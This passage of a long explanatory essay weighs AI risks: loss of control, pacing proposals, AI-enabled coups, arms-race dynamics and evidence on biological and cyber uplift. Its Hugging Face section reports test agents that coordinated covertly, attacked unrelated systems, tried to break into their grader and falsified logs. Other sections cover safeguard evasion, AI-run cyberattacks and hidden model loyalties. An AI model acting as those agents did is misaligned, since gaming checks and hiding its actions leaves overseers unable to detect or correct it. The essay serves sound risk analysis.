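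2. A system trained in this way may acquire goals that merely resembled the intended ones during training. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people invented contraception.
3. A system far more intelligent than people could pursue its goals in ways they could neither foresee nor stop.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the system off. The system would therefore have reason to get rid of people even if it bore them no ill will.

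None of these steps depends on what the builder wants. An American company, a Chinese ministry and a terrorist group would all get the same result, so keeping chips from China would not help if a laboratory in California built the system first. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that stops such work everywhere, with international monitoring of even small clusters of advanced chips.

The second step is the most disputed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that such arguments contain a hidden assumption that an AI system will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A participant in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, an online discussion of the essay, replies that this is "a carefully argued conclusion" and was never hidden. Today's models cannot settle the matter, because people can still correct them, and their behavior is limited evidence of how a system that people could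 not correct would behave.

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of their conclusion, which requires every step of the argument to hold. But someone much less convinced could still be alarmed. A person who accepted the first step and gave each of the other three a 50% chance, assuming the steps before it held, would put the probability of the conclusion at 12.5%.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

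Some people who build these systems give similar figures. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

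According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. NDTV quotes him as saying that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

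Coxon left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had nothing to gain from raising its value. Two senior colleagues who stayed supported him. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Samuel Marks said that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human intentions.

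If Hubinger's estimate were reliable, loss of control would be far ahead of every other risk. A 10% chance of losing eight billion people over the decade is an expected loss of 800 million lives, or 80 million a year, compared with 15,000 a year in the worked example for epidemics. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the expected loss would still be 80,000 lives a year.

But he published no calculation with it, and there are no earlier superintelligences to check it against. Axios called the warnings important but "impossible to validate or appraise". Coxon himself wrote that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*. In the same article, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses such arguments as science fiction. The number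 of worried insiders shows that the fear is sincere and common in the laboratories, but they read the same arguments and talk to each other, so their estimates are not independent.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best real example of AI agents doing damage without a hostile user is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the roughly 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the attackers were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them.

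According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that graded them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, and that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health data.

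No terrorist or spy had asked for any of this, so a safeguard that screens for malicious requests would have found nothing to block. Better isolation and closer monitoring of the agents' actions might have helped.

The agents were active from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Melanie Mitchell may well be right that OpenAI's staff could have switched the agents off, but that ability is of little use if staff do not know they need to use it.

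Hubinger partly agrees with Gates, who puts misuse first and regards loss of control as a later danger. NDTV quotes Hubinger as saying that present models pose little risk and that he worries about self-improving AI leading to superintelligence. He and Gates differ mainly over how soon that might happen. Demis Hassabis also agrees with Gates more about today's systems than about the timing. According to Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Hassabis called the recent incidents warning shots and said that major ones could come as early as 2027.

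A danger that is years away may still need attention first if its remedy takes longer to develop. Filters against biological misuse already exist and developers can improve them, but nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Gates's ordering of the dangers is therefore reasonable for deciding which laws to pass this year, but less so for deciding what research to fund.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

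Amodei had devoted much of his January essay to terrorists, but by September he was more worried about the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

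Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that a takeover of the whole internet was far-fetched because the internet is so divided. Amodei's forecast usefully includes a deadline, September 2027. But he said only that agents *could* have this ability by then, so the lack of a takeover would not prove him wrong.

He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express reported that this third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Sam Altman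 promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Amodei saw little sense in the pause proposed in 2023 but wanted to slow down in 2026. He says the 2023 models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas the 2026 models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these behaviors. He thinks an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he wrote that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He instead proposed a law that included speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

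Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy is self-defeating. Dario Amodei wants the company at the front so that others will copy its safety practices, but its being there also makes them go faster. Mowshowitz considers those practices far from adequate anyway. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. His question is about power as much as safety, because whoever sets the pace of AI also decides who gets to use the strongest systems.

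### Power at home

Military AI already gives governments new power. *Mind the Gap: Foundation Models and the Covert Proliferation of Military Intelligence, Surveillance, and Targeting*, a 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that the debate about dangerous uses of AI has focused far too much on hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that this has obscured current military uses of AI. Armed forces use it to gather intelligence, watch people and choose targets, and mistakes can kill civilians.

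Khlaaf and her two co-authors also think the emphasis has led to the wrong rules. Limits on computing power or on the release of model weights do little about the personal data inside commercial models, which an adversary might extract and use to find targets. They suggest keeping military systems and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

It is hard to show that talk of biological weapons caused the neglect of military AI, because governments had their own reasons to leave their armed forces out of the rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes. But Amodei's proposals give the charge some support. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government block a model only on those four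 grounds. A model could therefore pass all four tests even if it was very good at choosing targets for a bombing campaign.

Amodei discusses military AI separately in the same essay, and there he fears tyranny. A fully automated army of drones might obey an illegal order that professional soldiers might refuse. An AI system could also infer the most private details of every citizen's life from data that anyone can buy. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, stop the government from buying personal data for mass analysis, and perhaps give judges an off switch for military systems. However, he supports autonomous weapons for defence against foreign enemies, and a government that owned them for use abroad would also have them available at home.

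*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that people could use AI to seize power. Coup plotters have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow arrested Mikhail Gorbachev, but the coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

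Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could concentrate power. A head of state could commission AI systems that are openly loyal to him alone. A developer could train hidden loyalties into a model that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The reasoning resembles Amodei's argument about terrorists, but here AI gives an ambitious leader willing helpers rather than skill.

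Some precautions against foreign enemies could increase this risk. If a government keeps the best models secret and lets only a small group use them, terrorists and spies will have more trouble getting them, but nobody outside the group will know what its members are doing. Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing access among several institutions, checking models for hidden loyalties, and having developers adopt rules against helping with coups. Governments can follow this advice and still protect a model's weights from theft, because several agencies can use a model without holding copies of it.

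The conflict between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in early 2026 raised the same issue in practice. The department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Amodei refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. The department could fairly object that an unelected executive should not decide what the armed forces may do. But existing law was written before anyone could analyse a whole population's data cheaply, so a promise to obey it offered less protection than it seemed to.

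At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Altman named two major risks, according to Rai: that AI might advance faster than people can monitor it, and that a single company, individual or country might use it to impose its will on everyone else. The second risk applies to his own company too. In a survey of 272 AI experts that Rai also describes, the five risks with the highest expected severity up to 2030 included both concentration of power and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks.

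### Does naming an enemy feed an arms race?

Critics of the emphasis on hostile states also say that it makes governments hurry. International-relations scholars call the underlying problem a *security dilemma*, in which one country arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. A government that represses its own people is not necessarily planning to attack other countries, but it may start to prepare for war if they treat it as an enemy.

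A small model makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race to build powerful AI or to go slowly. Let W be the advantage a country gains by racing, p the extra chance of catastrophe that its racing creates, and D its loss if the catastrophe happens. Racing pays if

W > p × D

With invented values of 10 for W, 10% for p and 50 for D, the right-hand side is 5, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If both race, their advantages cancel out and each faces a 20% chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 10, so both would have been better off going slowly. If D were 200, the right-hand side would be 20, and each would do better to go slowly even if the other raced.

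Warnings about a rival state raise W, because they make coming second look worse, while warnings about loss of control raise p or D. The arms-race objection therefore applies much more to Schmidt's remarks about North Korea, Iran and Russia, and to Amodei's about authoritarian powers, than to Gates's about bioterrorists, whom every government wants to stop. Amodei has compared a nation without powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing an army of Second World War marines. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins" when he rejected the call to slow down, and a government that believes this will accept a great deal of risk to avoid losing.

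The usual reply is that rivals will build the technology anyway, so restraint would only hand it to them. This argument has some merit. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. Amodei therefore calls for strict export controls as well as a slowdown. In January he wrote that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to China's AI industry during the critical period (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

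The reply becomes weaker as America's lead grows. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks that Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If so, American companies could slow down for a year or two without being overtaken. The reply also does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that winning the race would kill the winner too. Coxon described researchers at rival laboratories reasoning the same way about each other, so the belief that others will not stop can itself keep everyone going.

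Export controls may also make a later agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leading country pauses while the other sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the lagging country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it gets fewer chips. Chinese commentators say that more restrictions will only push their companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Controls could still allow time to persuade Beijing of the danger, though a two-player model cannot show whether they would.

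Any agreement to slow down would also be hard to check. The 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them, and later arms treaties counted missiles that satellites could see. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the companies could tell the difference, but China and the United States would each have to let them in.

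### What the US–China dialogue has achieved

Rivalry between the United States and China has not prevented them from holding talks on AI. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Within two weeks of the essay, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, except that the White House called the technology "super intelligence".

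The agreement is evidence against the strongest form of the arms-race objection, that treating a country as an enemy makes cooperation with it impossible. But it does little to show that either side will slow down. At the time, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

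When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, Bessent said. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in 2024, about the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor the new understanding, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, KJZZ reports in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

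The United States and China kept competing that week. Two days before Trump landed, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Nanjing University professor Zhu Feng said the summit would not change America's basic choice of strategic competition.

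The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking it for a deliberate attack. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. Companies can also report only what they have noticed, so in the week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing.

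## How much AI adds to what attackers can do

The warnings from Gates, Amodei and McCallum depend on AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what attackers could already do without it. A rough formula shows where the extra risk could come from:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it succeeds

AI could lead more people to attempt an attack by making it look easier, raise attackers' chance of success, or increase the damage they do when they succeed. Nearly all research on uplift concerns the chance of success, because researchers can test people's skill but have no good way to count how many more people would try if attacks looked easier.

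Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the two can give opposite impressions. If AI raised an untrained person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, it would triple the chance, but the person would still almost certainly fail. If it raised a skilled team's chance from 30% to 45%, it would multiply the chance by only 1.5, but the team would be much more dangerous.

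How much AI adds also depends on what it is compared with. The sceptics of 2023 compared it with search engines. Jasper Götting, a researcher at the non-profit SecureBio, replies in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a ready-made answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". By 2026 the baseline also includes older AI models, some of which people can download and keep, so the risk a new model adds is smaller than the risk from AI as a whole.

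### Tests of knowledge

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. That skill matters because producing a virus takes more than following a recipe, as the microbiologist Michael Imperiale points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Three dozen experts answered questions in their own specialties, using any resources except language models and colleagues, and averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of them.

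A high score for a model does not mean that an untrained person can use it well. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could, by giving them eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Some had language models and others had only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

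The models often did even better without the novices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Part of that gap arose because the novices used older models, but Zhang and colleagues found that models frequently outscored the people they were helping. The study was also small, with only ten people taking the written and multiple-choice tests.

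Knowledge tests are cheap and quick to repeat for each new model. They were most useful when models did badly on them, because a model that could not answer the questions was unlikely to be much help to a terrorist. They lost this use when models overtook the experts, since a high score shows only that the model's lack of knowledge is no longer the obvious obstacle. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%.

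### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do the physical work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual biological filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

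The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. They had safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

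Four people completed the task with AI and five without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers and the outside forecasters had expected a quite different result.

| Completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
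| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They had overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

The participants with AI did do better at some of the smaller tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

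### Why the result leaves the question open

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result, but concludes with some confidence that AI did not have a *large* effect.

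The models are also out of date. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and participants had access to it for only the last two weeks. Progress since then matters more for some obstacles than for others. Many scientists think a lack of tacit knowledge stops novices, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which fits this view, because a video, unlike a written answer, can show how to handle a flask.

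The participants lacked manual skill, but they also received bad advice. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told the Hindustan Times that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, described in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, also found that incorrect advice was frequent. This makes the result less reassuring about newer models, because developers can correct bad advice far more easily than they can give someone practice.

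The participants may have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. In other ways the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, while an attacker would have to find everything, join the steps together and avoid the police.

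Most amateurs could still fail at the remaining work. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is less than 1%. She infers that help with some steps would leave the overall odds very low. That is right if AI helps with only one step, since making one step certain would raise the total only from 0.8% to 1.6%. If AI made all seven steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total would be about 8%, roughly ten times as high. The trial showed little sign of such compounding. The estimated multiplier for the three core tasks together was 1.32, no higher than for a typical single task. Perhaps the same few able people tend to succeed at every task, whatever tools they have.

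### From instructions to a weapon

Researchers at RAND have stressed both the difficulty of turning instructions into a working weapon and the risk of overestimating that difficulty. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, RAND said in 2025 that an attacker would still need specialised expertise and the ability to turn instructions into laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND also published, think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a complicated explosive. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate.

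The Norwegian case shows that a motivated amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. But that case involved an explosive rather than a living organism, and Brent and McKelvey assessed the poliovirus guidance through conversation. The novices in the trial tried to follow such guidance in a laboratory, and nearly all failed.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway, shows that motive and money may not be enough to carry out a deadly biological attack. In the early 1990s it had a great deal of money and thousands of members, some of them trained scientists. It tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and released material in the Tokyo area several times, but nobody is known to have died from it. Its deadliest attacks used sarin, a chemical agent. TechRound reports that RAND, in a preliminary study, attributed the failure with botulinum toxin to a poor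 understanding of the bacterium and said AI could "swiftly bridge such knowledge gaps".

A secret group has trouble getting advice, because every expert it approaches might go to the police. A chatbot could have told Aum's scientists what they were doing wrong without their recruiting anyone. But they might not have listened, because they were working in haste for a leader who expected success, and better information would not have changed that. The Aum case supports the view that biological weapons are hard to make, but a single case cannot show how much easier AI would have made them.

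### Experts who play the attacker

Companies and governments also ask experts to try to misuse a model, a practice called red-teaming. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, teams planned imaginary biological attacks, some with language models and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were, and thought none of them viable.

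More recent red-teamers have been less reassured. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises an April 2026 New York Times investigation. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot he tested had described further steps in a hypothetical attack, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The chatbot's developer added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm.

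Relman's test shows what answers a skilled questioner can get from a model. He can recognise a good answer and discard a bad one, which the novices in the laboratory often could not do. The test also does not measure uplift, because no second expert tried the same thing with a search engine. The companies' reply is incomplete too, because even if every fact in a plan is public, choosing the right facts and putting them in order is a large part of the work.

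Companies publish their own assessments in system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but placed it below CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. In September Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1, the lower threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2. The company itself decides where a gradual ability becomes a dangerous one, and outsiders cannot easily check its judgements.

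AI models may also help attackers by operating other software. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents on specialised programs for biological research and design. The agents managed the initial steps, which could lower the expertise needed to use such programs. Lee and colleagues recommended further tests of whether agents can design something with them. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute have already used specialised models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, though they were experts with a laboratory.

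### What biologists have asked of Claude

Companies that run AI models can partly see whether people with dangerous aims are using them, which no test can show. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes five cases in biology. All the users were working scientists who had got round the company's blocks on their regions, and several of their projects had state support. Their subjects included bird flu, relatives of the smallpox virus and toxins. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm, since the same research could lead to a vaccine or a medicine.

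The help they received varied widely. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the filters limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mostly did clerical tasks and helped with planning. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour.

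A search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that such institutions want its models and hide their use of them, but says they don't indicate an imminent attack. That agrees with McCallum's description of AI-aided biological weapons as "not yet realised". But Anthropic can report only the activity it noticed, and no company would have a record of an attacker using a downloaded model.

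### Cyberattacks with AI

For cyberattacks, some of the evidence comes from real incidents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. Claude also reported finding passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

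The attack on the Mexican government did more damage. The Straits Times, citing the security company Check Point, reports that an attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker set the tasks and left the models to work out the steps between them. The breach exposed about 400 million tax, health, electoral and other records, roughly three for every person in Mexico.

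Anthropic's September 2026 account described further cases. A Russian-speaking group, whose methods were consistent with Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products detected its software and to rebuild the software until it went undetected. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one operation lasting about 34 hours, agents did nearly all the work.

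None of these cases can be compared with the same attack attempted without AI. Hackers stole government records long before language models existed, and the Mexican attacker might have broken into some of the agencies anyway. The companies that uncover such attacks also choose which to describe, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. There is strong evidence that AI now does much of the work in some attacks, but weaker evidence about how many attacks would have failed or never started without it.

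Controlled tests fill part of this gap. AISI found that models went from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level tasks in 2025, which usually require over ten years of experience. In 2026 it also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack without help. Its simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", involves about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

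The simulated networks contain deliberate weaknesses, have no staff defending them, and don't penalise an intruder for actions that would set off alarms. A model that completes one could probably take over a small, badly defended business network, but a bank with a security team would be a harder target. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents showed that a real company's defences can also fail.

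### Who gains most

AI adds different things for different attackers, depending on what they lacked before.

| Attacker | Usual obstacles | What AI has added so far | What nobody has yet demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person without training | Knowledge, practical skill, materials | Much better answers on biology tests; hacking that once took a team | Large uplift in laboratory work |
| Criminal or militant group | Too few specialists | Cheap technical labour | A biological weapon made with AI |
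| Government agency or laboratory | Time and staff | Faster research, and espionage against many targets at once | A novel weapon that AI made possible |

In cyberattacks, AI has helped unskilled attackers the most, relative to what they could do before. Anthropic writes that a politically motivated hacker with stolen access, several criminals and a state spy each kept up campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, the company found that dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised the AI's work rather than by their technical skill. State hackers could already break into well-defended networks, so they gain mainly speed and scale.

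In biology, AI may for now help experts more than novices, because a trained virologist with a laboratory can use good advice at once, while a novice with a chatbot still has to carry out the laboratory work successfully. The system card's concern about "well-resourced" actors is consistent with this, as is the grant application drafted in an hour. However, Amodei's argument about lone terrorists depends on AI helping novices, and the laboratory trial provides direct evidence only about novices.

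A weapons cell in northern Yemen falls between the two. Anthropic found that the cell's members had used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance programs for rockets and missiles. They already had engineering knowledge and hardware, and they test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. AI saved them from having to hire programmers, but it did not give them a working weapon.

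### Safeguards and open-weight models

Safeguards can stop some requests, slow down others and push users towards weaker models. In one of the biology cases, Anthropic's filters blocked every exchange about a grant to alter a mosquito-borne virus, and the company banned the accounts. The people running the platform returned within days, then modified it so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other developers.

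Filters are least effective when research is hardest to classify. The projects on toxins went ahead largely unimpeded because the filters were designed to stop novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to verified users. Ordinary refusals seem even weaker than filters. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards, although the models they used are now old.

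None of this restrains an attacker who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two such models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, and got as far in "The Last Ones" as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The models' safeguards did little to stop the testers, who could usually get past a refusal by asking again.

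A safeguard on a closed model therefore gives only temporary protection. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an unusually large advance in April 2026, and the same lag would have given everyone an open-weight equivalent between August and November. AISI warned against assuming the lag would hold, and the next big release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, suggests it was right. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at offensive cyber tasks but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports. Kimi K3 also did not refuse to help with attacks.

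AI can help defenders use the delay to find and repair weaknesses. The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI model for approved security professionals found unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, which Google then fixed. But a hospital that takes a year to update its software gains little from a six-month delay.

Nobody has published an equally careful measurement of the lag for biology. AISI's trends report put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in late 2025. If biology is similar, models as good as those in the laboratory trial became freely available by about the spring of 2026, and no company can now add a filter to them. Controls outside the model, such as screening DNA orders, therefore matter more. When Amodei wrote his January essay, no federal rule required American suppliers to do this screening. By November, Homeland Security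 Newswire was listing a report in *Science* that biosecurity experts had praised new American rules for ordering synthetic DNA, with reservations.

### Results that would change minds

Repeating the laboratory trial with the best models of 2026 would provide the most useful new evidence on biology. METR (2026), in an article by a researcher who helped to run the first trial, gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result whose importance people could now judge, because the trial established how well novices do without AI. A gain that large should persuade many of those who think AI adds little, and it would be fairly easy to detect. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 80 people in each group, nearly the size of the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about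 320 in each group.

People who think AI adds a great deal should become less worried if a trial of that larger size found no effect, provided the participants were well trained in using AI and the models had no filters. Another null result from a trial with 75 people in each group should barely change anyone's view. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and METR thinks the shortage of people able to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money. It recommends a trial about every six months.

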